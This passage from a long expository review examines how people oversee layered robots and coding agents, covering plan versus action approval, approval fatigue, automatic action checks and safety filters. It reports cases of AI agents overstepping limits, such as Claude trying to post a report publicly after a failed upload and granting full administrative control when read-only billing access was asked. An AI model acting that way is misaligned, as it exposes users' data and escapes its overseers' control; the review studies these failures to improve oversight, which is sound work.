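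Eighteen people tried the system on a real robot arm, and 17 preferred it to a version that planned only for success. Twelve liked it even more when they worded the instruction themselves, but they always tried this last, when they had the most practice. Half chose the middle of three settings for the fast controller, and the other half chose the fastest. Sixteen of the 18 had experience in robotics, so a less experienced group might well choose differently.

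The study shows that people notice and value a robot following their preferences about movement as well as about the task. It doesn't show at which level their guidance is most useful, because Thumm and colleagues compared preferences with no preferences, rather than one level with another. The language model took 29 seconds on average to process a request, which is acceptable before a handover but far too slow for changing a movement halfway through.

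In a separate simulation, the model wrote usable scoring programs in all 30 trials. It had the most trouble with ambiguous requests, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible".

Thumm and colleagues also give a reason not to collect preferences for each level separately. A person may insist that the screwdriver point away from them if the robot moves fast and may touch them, but care much less if it moves slowly, so their preference about the movement depends on a setting in the level below. It can also depend on the level above. If the robot has to put the screwdriver down and pick it up again before the handover, the person has no reason to care about the first grip.

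### Robots that run at two speeds

Several robot makers now build the slow and fast layers out of neural networks. The slow layer is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and has general knowledge about objects and instructions. The fast layer is a motor policy, a smaller network that turns camera images and joint positions into movement. In Helix, which the company Figure introduced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, the slow layer runs 7 to 9 times a second and the fast layer 200 times. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, the slow layer runs about 10 times a second and the fast layer about 120 times.

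The fast layer runs about 12 times as fast as the slow one in GR00T N1, and 22 to 29 times as fast in Helix. Both ratios exceed the factor of ten that NIST recommends for nested control loops. Even the slow layers are fast by human standards. Helix's slow layer updates about 24 times while a person speaks a three-second instruction, so the person is working at a level above both.

The person also can't adjust what passes between Helix's two layers. The slow layer sends the fast one a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so someone who dislikes what the robot is doing can change the original instruction but can't read the current subgoal and correct it.

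### Correcting a robot in words

In *Hi Robot* (Shi et al., 2025), the upper layer instructs the lower layer in ordinary words. The upper layer, a vision-language model, reads the person's request and the camera images and produces a short command, such as to pick up one slice of bread, which the lower layer carries out. The upper layer runs again about once a second, or as soon as the person speaks. Someone can therefore interrupt a robot that is clearing a table to say that an object isn't rubbish, and the upper layer changes the next command while the lower layer continues to handle the movement.

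The researchers tested this on real robots that cleared tables, made sandwiches and packed groceries. The robots followed instructions more accurately than versions with GPT-4o as the upper layer or with no upper layer. This shows that a layered robot can make good use of a spoken correction. Here too, though, the algorithms being compared received the same kind of human input, so the test doesn't show whether speaking takes less effort than guiding the arm by hand.

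The surgical robot SRT-H also passes words between its layers. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. The upper layer names the next step or issues a correction, such as moving one arm slightly to the left, and the lower layer moves the instruments. The robot completed the stage on all eight pig gallbladders tested, all of which had been removed from the animals.

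No person intervened in those eight operations, so the corrections came from the robot's own upper layer, which had learned to give them from examples people supplied. The robot's success is evidence that words are a good format for commands between layers. It also weakens the case for permanently keeping a person there to give corrections, at least those that a machine can learn from examples.

### One level at a time

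In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, a paper on military planning, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) observed that research on learning in hierarchies is usually limited to two levels, and that people give feedback at only one. They wanted methods that let people take part at several levels, since an army has staff at each.

In most of the work covered here, people guide only the higher levels. Bougie and Ichise's annotators chose only subgoals, and the people who talk to Hi Robot address only its upper layer. There have been exceptions since at least 2018, when Le and colleagues' method took demonstrations at two levels. Text2Interaction takes preferences at three.

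Text2Interaction also largely avoids the problem, because the person gives one instruction and the language model decides which parts of it concern the plan, the movement or the controller. Madison and colleagues had in mind a harder case, in which different people guide different layers at the same time. A commander might want a vehicle to arrive quickly while the operator responsible for its movement wants it to go slowly, and the system would need a rule for whose instruction takes priority.

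## Approving plans and approving single commands

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and check the results. A developer using one often has to review the same job at two levels. They accept or reject a plan of several steps before it starts (plan approval) and a single command just before it runs (action approval).

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent may propose to back up the old database, copy the records, compare the two copies and delete the originals, and the developer can approve this plan with one decision. Carrying it out may take forty commands, and the developer may have to approve many of those too. The difficulty is the number of decisions rather than their pace, because the agent waits for each answer.

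### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people share these decisions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as the choice of approach or the test for when the job is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit and how to word the code. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

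This fits Poole and Mackworth's claim that people typically interact with layered systems at the higher levels. But the percentages don't show how many decisions of each kind there were. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a person who made the average share of each would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, so more than half of their decisions would still be about execution.

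In a typical session the person writes about four prompts, and each sets off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The number varies with who makes the decisions and how well the person knows the subject:

| Kind of session | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| The person makes over 80% of the execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions | About 16 |
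| The person is a novice at the task | About 5 |
| The person is an expert at the task | About 12 |

A model also rated people's expertise based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. The rating applies to the task rather than the job title, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script has to enforce.

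Experts also bring different work, which explains much of the gap. Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, and found that each step up the five-point scale from novice to expert went with 9 per cent more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41 per cent (1.09⁴), compared with the 140 per cent increase in the raw figures, from 5 to 12.

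All these figures depend on a model's reading of the sessions. Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check on the model's reading. The study also leaves out unattended sessions, where people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions.

### Rejecting plans and rejecting prompts

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of the permission prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rejection rate for prompts at 7 per cent.

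It is tempting to conclude that people review plans thirteen times as carefully, but a rejection rate doesn't measure care. Suppose that a share b of the requests is bad. The reviewer rejects a share d of the bad requests and a share f of the acceptable ones. Then:

share rejected = b·d + (1 − b)·f

A perfect reviewer and a poor one could both reject 3 per cent of commands. The perfect reviewer would do so if 3 per cent of the commands were bad, by rejecting exactly those. If only 1 per cent were bad, a poor reviewer could reach about the same rate by stopping just 14 per cent of the bad commands and rejecting 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones for other reasons.

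The figure for plans is just as ambiguous. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another software library. Someone who rejected 39 per cent of plans purely on taste would stop 39 per cent of the dangerous ones by accident, though the agent's next draft might contain the same danger.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained planted defects. It distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Rejection rates measure behavioural oversight, but measuring effective oversight requires planting defects and seeing who catches them.

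### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic did this for single commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the study would evaluate them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.) An automatic check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals for commands blocked and the two counts where the tester and the check disagreed, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

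| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the check stopped 89 per cent. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, which is six more than the check alone. A person who saw only the commands that the check flagged as doubtful might do better, because the testers also had to answer all the routine prompts.

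Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different testers rather than the same testers at different points in a session. If careless testers clicked faster and reached 50 prompts more often, that would explain some of the fall. Tiredness within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" before the session began.

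The rate for developers at work could be quite different. The testers worked in an environment built only for the study, where a deleted file would have done them no harm. Someone working on their own project has more to lose and knows better which commands belong in it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and published these results to explain why the automatic check would become the default. It says that business users of the check ship about 25 per cent more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Its other evidence comes from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the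 automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent in the trial, so the comparison also needs a false-alarm rate. An earlier version of the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions when Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

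The biggest limitation in comparing the two levels is that every planted fault was a single command, so we don't know whether the people who reject 39 per cent of plans are any better at catching danger in plans than in commands. A test would show the same people the same danger in both forms. For example, the plan in one session would include a step to clear out the live customer table, and the prompt in another would show the command that deletes it.

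### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

It means that asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two gates for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. Most people would call the second gate safer, but its routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. The trade-off is a product of two chances:

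chance of stopping a dangerous command = chance that the gate asks about it × chance that the person notices

If the rates from Anthropic's trial carry over, a person who had to approve every command would soon notice only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. With a selective gate that rarely required approval, the person might still notice 17 per cent of the dangerous commands they reviewed. The selective gate would then stop more dangerous commands overall, as long as it sent more than about 29 per cent (5/17) of them for review. Neither result is good, since even a selective gate that sent every dangerous command for review would stop only 17 per cent of them.

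Many people deal with the prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge (a few reports involved both).

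Reading an approval prompt more carefully wouldn't help if the prompt is uninformative. A request to run *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, and a person may see nothing wrong with either request, even though the harm comes from doing one after the other.

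A plan would show both steps together, so reviewing plans would be useful even if reviewers never got tired. This helps only if the plan is detailed enough. A plan to "share the results with the team" might not mention that the results include the customer list.

### Rules that people set in advance

A standing rule, such as "never delete anything", could replace hundreds of approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. A model reviewed the actions for another group. The rest chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,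 deleting something, and accessing private information.

The group with rules got the worst protection. Its blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. The group set 140 rules, which implies 35 people and 245 unrequested actions. Of those actions, 148 ran, so the group blocked about 40 per cent. The differences imply that the people who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent and the model about 54 per cent.

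Most of the failures happened at the lower level. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, people approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was not reliable once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules.

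Choosing "ask" was sensible because spending, sending and deleting each included both requested and unrequested actions. "Never" would have blocked a purchase the user wanted, and "allow" would have permitted one they didn't. A plan for the day could have named the particular purchase, so the result is stronger evidence against coarse rules than against high-level instructions in general. This doesn't explain why people with rules approved more of the unrequested actions than people without them. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the three designs differ in too many ways for the experiment to show this.

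The people who were asked to approve each of Yan's actions did far better than Anthropic's testers, at about 60 per cent compared with 13.6 per cent. They had only 18 prompts to answer, and the right answer to 7 of them was to reject the action. A developer who has just approved fifty harmless commands has much less reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

### Editing the plan or watching the steps

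*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two levels directly. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an assistant that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could check each action and correct or replace it, and others could do both or neither. Three of the tasks came with a flawed plan and three with a good one.

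The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes over all six tasks and for three of them:

| What people could change | All six tasks | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarms (good plan) | Trip to Japan (good plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

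In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Most people who could edit the plan didn't split it successfully. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and people who edited it made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was also right, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't fix this, and fewer than a quarter of the people who could change the actions got a correct result.

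He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the actions helps more consistently than involvement in the plan. The evidence for this is weak, because the four averages over all tasks do not differ significantly, and being able to change the actions made a significant difference to correct outcomes only in the trip task.

Participants often couldn't tell a good plan from a flawed one. In the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3 and 27 per cent of people in each group judged the plan correctly, and most of the rest trusted it. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Being able to edit the plan didn't improve people's judgement of it, and made their judgement worse in the alarm task.

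Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 attempts ended with a wrong result, and someone who checked only the plan would have missed all of them. In almost half of these failures, the assistant chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In almost all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the error rates are out of date. But the difference in what a reviewer can see at each level doesn't depend on the model. The set-up also made plan review harder than necessary. The rule of one action per step was new to the participants, and they couldn't change the plan once the assistant had started, so some may have noticed the missing currency transaction too late to add a step.

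### Planning together with the agent

Microsoft's Magentic-UI removes that restriction. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a list of steps in ordinary language, which the person edits or asks the agent to change until they accept it. The person can pause the work at any time to change later steps or use the browser themselves. If the agent decides it needs a new plan, it has to get approval again.

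The system also asks for approval of some single actions. Its developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions that require web searches and work with files. Working alone, it answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With help from a simulated user, this rose to 51.9 per cent, although the system asked for help on only 10 per cent of the questions. The simulated user was another language model that had a human-written plan for answering each question.

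Some of the gain came from the simulated user supplying answers rather than from good steering. In 18 per cent of the tasks, the agent produced no answer and the user gave one instead. The user also gave the answer away in up to 6 per cent of the tasks where the agent did produce one. Because the user both commented on the plan and answered questions during the work, the test can't separate the value of planning together from the value of help with single steps.

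Twelve people also spent an hour using the system to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets at the same time. Seven of them edited plans to add their own preferences. This supports the suspicion that many rejections of Claude Code's plans are about taste. Such rejections can still be useful, because the agent doesn't know the person's preferences.

Ten of the twelve also tried to change the plan after the work had begun. They hadn't thought of all their criteria in advance, as research on how people form preferences would predict. The agent did not always follow the changes, and one participant complained that it stuck to its original idea.

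Half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. So people may be willing to review a few commands as well as the plan, if those commands have consequences.

Mozannar and colleagues did not test whether people caught dangerous plans, but some participants noticed problems and let them pass. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but decided to trust the answer.

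### Taking the plan for the work

After approving a plan, people may judge the finished work by it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, five developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They checked the plan because this was much easier than checking the code. This can mislead them because a good plan can still end in failure, as in the 235 cases that He and colleagues reported.

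Reading a record of the agent's actions is more direct, but people miss things there too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed such records overlooked small errors with large effects. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an interface designed to help people find errors in these records raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The same paper cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

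This suggests that a designer may gain more by preventing bad actions from reaching the person than by giving the person a better place to catch them. It does not show whether a person is consistently good or bad at review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

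### When agents plan further ahead

If agents can plan and carry out longer jobs, people may make fewer decisions about each job, and those decisions may be at a higher level. To see whether this is happening, we need to distinguish how long a task would take a person, how long an agent runs unattended, and who sets the agent's goal.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the first of these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, by now an older model, and adds figures for how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user:

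| Quantity | Reported figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task length in human time | Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly 5 hours | How long the agent runs, and who chose the task |
| Unattended running time | Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds; in early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes | How hard the work is, and who chose it |
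| Who sets the aim | People make about 70% of the planning decisions | How long or hard the work is |

An agent that does five hours of human work in 20 minutes counts as running for 20 minutes. A script that copies files all night runs for hours, but its task is trivial and a person set its aim in one line. Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, partly on the grounds that five hours is much longer than the longest turns. But it also warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, so this part of the argument is weak.

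The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then shortened somewhat. The middle of the range hardly changed. Unattended work therefore grew in only a small share of use, at least in interactive sessions.

Systems can also run for much longer while people continue to set the aim. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem's statement was centuries old, and a program could check whether the proof was correct. In another project, Claude, working on its own, trained models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, or behaviour that departs from what a model's developers want. It improved the scores for all ten, but Anthropic had given it the task and the public benchmarks that measured success.

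In both projects, people could leave most of the planning to the agent because they had decided what would count as done. That is harder to decide for a request such as "make the app easier to use". The developer may not know what they want until they see a version, so they have to come back during the work.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this share rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that people interrupt rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

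The rise in interruptions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experienced people catch more dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced people may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

The agent can also ask people for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Such questions keep people involved in planning without making them approve every command, if the agent recognises when it needs an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

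People still seem to contribute at the higher level. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved what they set out to do and hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed it. Novices had verified successes in 15 per cent of sessions, and people with intermediate expertise or more in 28 to 33 per cent. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 per cent for people in software jobs and 29 per cent for everyone else.

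So knowing the subject may help people direct an agent more than knowing how to code does. However, models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the person corrected Claude rather than the other way round. A session that went well could therefore make the person look more expert than they were. A better study would measure people's knowledge before they start and then see whose projects succeed.

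## Keeping the lower layers within what the person asked

A person who knows the subject well can still fail to direct a machine from above if the layers below lose information. Instructions have to keep their meaning as each layer turns them into more detailed commands, and the reports that come back have to keep the facts the person needs for the next instruction. Instructions or reports can lose this information even when every layer passes its own tests.

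### When a plan can be filled in

High-level planners save time by ignoring details, which a lower layer must fill in. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, worked out when this is safe. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a fully detailed solution, the lower layer can fill in every abstract plan for that problem without revising the plan.

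Their longer paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, gives the example of a robot that must get from room 1 to room 2. The door between the rooms starts closed and must be closed again at the end. The abstract planner ignores whether doors are open, so its plan has a single step, going through the door. The lower level then adds opening the door before that step and closing it afterward.

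This works because the robot can always open or close the door without leaving the room it is in. More generally, the property holds if the lower layer can always prepare for the next abstract step without disturbing anything the abstract plan relies on.

Now suppose the rooms have two doors, and one is locked with no key. The abstract planner also ignores locks, so it treats a plan through either door as valid, but the robot can carry out only the one through the unlocked door. A solution exists, but not every abstract plan leads to one, so this hierarchy lacks the property.

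When it holds, the property saves much searching. Suppose a plan has five steps, and the lower layer has four ways to carry out each. If it can choose for each step separately, it has at most 20 options to check, but if the choices affect each other, it may have to check 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives a similar result for plans written in formal logic, and adds that the lower level needs complete information for the method to work every time.

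Engineers can rarely count on every valid abstract plan having a workable detailed version. Bacchus and Yang call this property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice", and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) makes the same point. However, in hierarchies of this kind, removing the details from a successful detailed plan always leaves a valid abstract plan. A person looking at the abstract level will therefore find an outline of every workable plan, along with plans that only look workable.

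Bacchus and Yang also estimated how often the search fails. In their model, each plan has B possible versions at the next level down, and each version can be refined further with probability p, so a plan has B × p usable versions on average. If this number is below 1, the chance of finding a complete plan falls towards zero as the number of levels grows. With four versions per plan and three levels to go, the search fails about 72 per cent of the time if p is 0.2, and about 8 per cent of the time if p is 0.5.

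The model treats the versions as independent, which overstates the planner's chance of finding one that works. In the locked-door example, every version of the plan that goes through that door fails for the same reason.

### An object the robot can't reach

*Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning* (Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of this problem in robotics. A task planner tells a robot arm to pick up an object. The plan seems valid, but the arm can't grasp the object without hitting another one that is in the way. Many planners detect this only when they try to compute the movement. They then add a rule against that step and start again, sometimes dozens of times.

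Yan and colleagues tried to predict such failures. They gave a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a description of the task, and the model wrote rules, such as not taking things out of closed containers. In tests on a simulated shelf with up to eight blocks, the rules it wrote after seeing one three-block problem worked for all 30 problems. The robot planned faster than with the older methods, although the published planning times exclude the time the model took to write the rules.

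A rule like this can also be too strict and exclude plans that would have worked. If the planner finds no plan, the system prompts the model to loosen the rules. But if the planner finds a plan that is worse than one the rule excluded, nothing triggers a correction.

A person at the top may not notice that the robot has taken a different route, because it still reaches the goal. That is fine if they care only about the goal. But suppose someone sends a hospital robot through the left-hand door because patients are asleep behind the right-hand one. If the left-hand door is locked, a planner that knows the destination but not the reason for the route will switch to the right-hand door.

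In a similar case at Anthropic, when an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Either step would have made the report available, which may have been all the subgoal required. According to Anthropic, its automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

In hierarchical learning, a higher policy can also set subgoals that the lower one can't reach. The lower policy may improve with practice, but practice won't help when the obstacle is something like a locked door.

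### The robot that turned on the radio

So far, every layer has worked towards the goal it received. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, describes a robot for which this is less clear. The robot has to put object A into storage, but object B is in the way. The top layer plans to grip A. A lower layer works out that B has to move first and passes the job of gripping B to a layer below it, which turns on the radio, then grips B. The rest of the job goes as expected, and A ends up in storage.

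Armstrong gives two programs that would produce this behaviour:

| | Radio as a tool | Radio as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's goal | B is in the gripper | B is in the gripper, and the "enjoyment" variable is true |
| Why it turns on the radio | Its list of methods wrongly includes the radio as a way to grip B | Its list of methods includes the radio as a way to make "enjoyment" true |
| How to describe the music | A mistake | A deliberate step towards an extra goal |

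If the robot treats the radio as a tool, the whole robot is trying to store A and makes one mistake. But if the radio is a goal, Armstrong thinks the robot's "true goal" is underspecified and could be storing A, playing music or some mixture. The layer might even be a human employee who likes to work with the radio on, which few people would call a fault in the company's goals. He suggests looking at how the rest of the system treats the extra goal. If another module reviews the robot's work and keeps recommending that someone delete "enjoyment", this is evidence that storage is the real goal. If the other modules leave it alone, the question stays open.

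This challenges the idea that a person at the top sets the goal for the whole stack. A single run of the robot fits both programs, so the objection is fair against anyone who hopes to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. But more runs would distinguish the two. If someone breaks the radio, the program that uses it as a tool tries it, fails, and grips B in the ordinary way. The program that has it as a goal can also grip B, but "enjoyment" never becomes true. As Armstrong wrote it, this program keeps looping, so the layer above can't proceed and A never reaches storage.

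This difference matters more to the person than what the robot's true goal is. They asked for A to be in storage, and an extra goal in a lower layer can prevent that whether or not it counts as the robot's own preference. They can also judge the robot by what they asked for, which an outside observer trying to infer the goal can't do.

Armstrong's objection is stronger when nobody can read the lower layer's program. A learned policy has no line labelled "enjoyment", and its designers may have rewarded it for something besides reaching its subgoal. For example, the lower layer in Bougie and Ichise's game-playing program earned a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't predict. The bonus helped it explore, but it also added a goal that the people choosing subgoals did not set. Designers can look for side effects by changing the conditions, as with the broken radio, but they can only test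 conditions they think of.

Observers can make the opposite mistake and see a preference where there is only a convenient routine. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who takes a taxi because it is familiar, even though a better route exists. A program built on the assumption that people choose every action separately could infer that this person likes sitting in taxis. The paper therefore models people as choosing between routines as well as single actions, and uses the Boltzmann formula for both. This helps only if the observer knows which routines the person has.

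### Read-only access

A lower layer can also go beyond an instruction without pursuing an extra goal. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the account. The automatic check stopped the action before it ran because the role granted far more access than the person had requested.

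The administrative role would have met the request in a narrow sense, because anyone who has it can read the bills. A test of whether the new user can see the bills would not detect the extra permissions that come with the role. The person meant for the agent to grant read access and nothing more. The words "read-only" set that limit, but a lower layer that receives the subgoal "give this user access to billing" gets no such limit.

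In the blocked-object case, the lower layer had no acceptable way to carry out the plan. In the billing-access case, it had at least one acceptable way and one very bad one, and both passed the obvious test. The downward refinement property would not have helped, because it guarantees only that some set of steps achieves the goal and places no limits on what else those steps do.

One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Anthropic, which sells the tool, chose this one to show its check working. But the error is easy to understand. Broad permissions make many jobs easier, and while an agent with too little access finds out when its next step fails, excess access causes no failure to alert it.

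### Limits in the fast layer

Designers can enforce some limits on a lower layer with a safety filter, a fast check that blocks or alters commands that would break a stated limit. The filter sits just above the motors and checks every command, whichever layer it came from, so enforcement doesn't depend on the higher layers.

Take a robot that must not go over the edge of a loading dock. Let d be its distance from the edge in metres. The filter caps the robot's speed towards the edge at a constant times this margin:

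speed towards the edge ≤ α × d

If α is 0.5 per second and the margin is 10 metres, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second. Suppose that the planner keeps requesting 3 metres per second:

| Margin | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 5 metres per second | 3 metres per second |
| 6 metres | 3 metres per second | 3 metres per second |
| 4 metres | 2 metres per second | 2 metres per second |
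| 1 metre | 0.5 metres per second | 0.5 metres per second |

The filter leaves the planner's command alone until the robot is 6 metres from the edge, and then slows it more and more.

To see why the robot never goes over, write the cap as a rule about how quickly the margin can shrink:

dd/dt ≥ −α·d

The rule keeps dd/dt + α·d at zero or above. The rate of change of d × e^(αt) is e^(αt) × (dd/dt + α·d), so d × e^(αt) can never decrease. The margin after t seconds is therefore at least the starting margin times e^(−αt). A robot that starts 10 metres away and always drives toward the edge as fast as the filter allows is still about 7 centimetres from it after 10 seconds, and keeps getting closer without ever reaching it.

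This guarantee holds for any planner and any instruction. The robot will stop short of the edge even if the person chooses a foolish destination or the planner has a serious bug. A limit that the planner merely takes into account doesn't give this protection, because a mistake in the planner can remove the limit.

The guarantee does depend on the robot itself:

- **Brakes.** To follow the cap exactly, the robot has to slow down at α² × d. At 10 metres this is 2.5 metres per second, every second. If its tyres can manage only 1, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and goes over the edge. Lowering α to 0.3 would cap the speed at 3 metres per second and require braking of only 0.9.
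- **Sensors.** If the distance sensor reads 2 metres too high, the filter still allows 1 metre per second when the robot is at the edge.
- **Things that move.** The cap on the robot's own speed protects it from a fixed edge. If a forklift drives towards it, the margin can shrink to zero while the robot stands still.

The robot also needs a lower layer that reaches the permitted speed quickly enough, for the same reason as the robot in the earlier example that drove at a wall. A filter doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task. If a parcel lies exactly at the edge, the robot will keep getting closer without ever reaching it. A planner that gets no report of this may keep sending the same command.

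### "Stay within your task"

The same kind of filter would be useful for the billing case, but most tasks, unlike the loading dock, have no number for how close the system is to breaking the limit. Matni and colleagues express safety limits as a set of allowed physical states, such as the range of speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly. An engineer can measure the state, calculate its distance from the boundary and slow the machine down as it gets closer.

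An engineer can't measure whether an agent is staying within its task. Whether granting a role is within the task depends on what somebody asked for and meant, and a program can't read that from the state of the account. A filter also can't slow the agent as it approaches a limit, because the agent can go from no access to full administrative control with one command.

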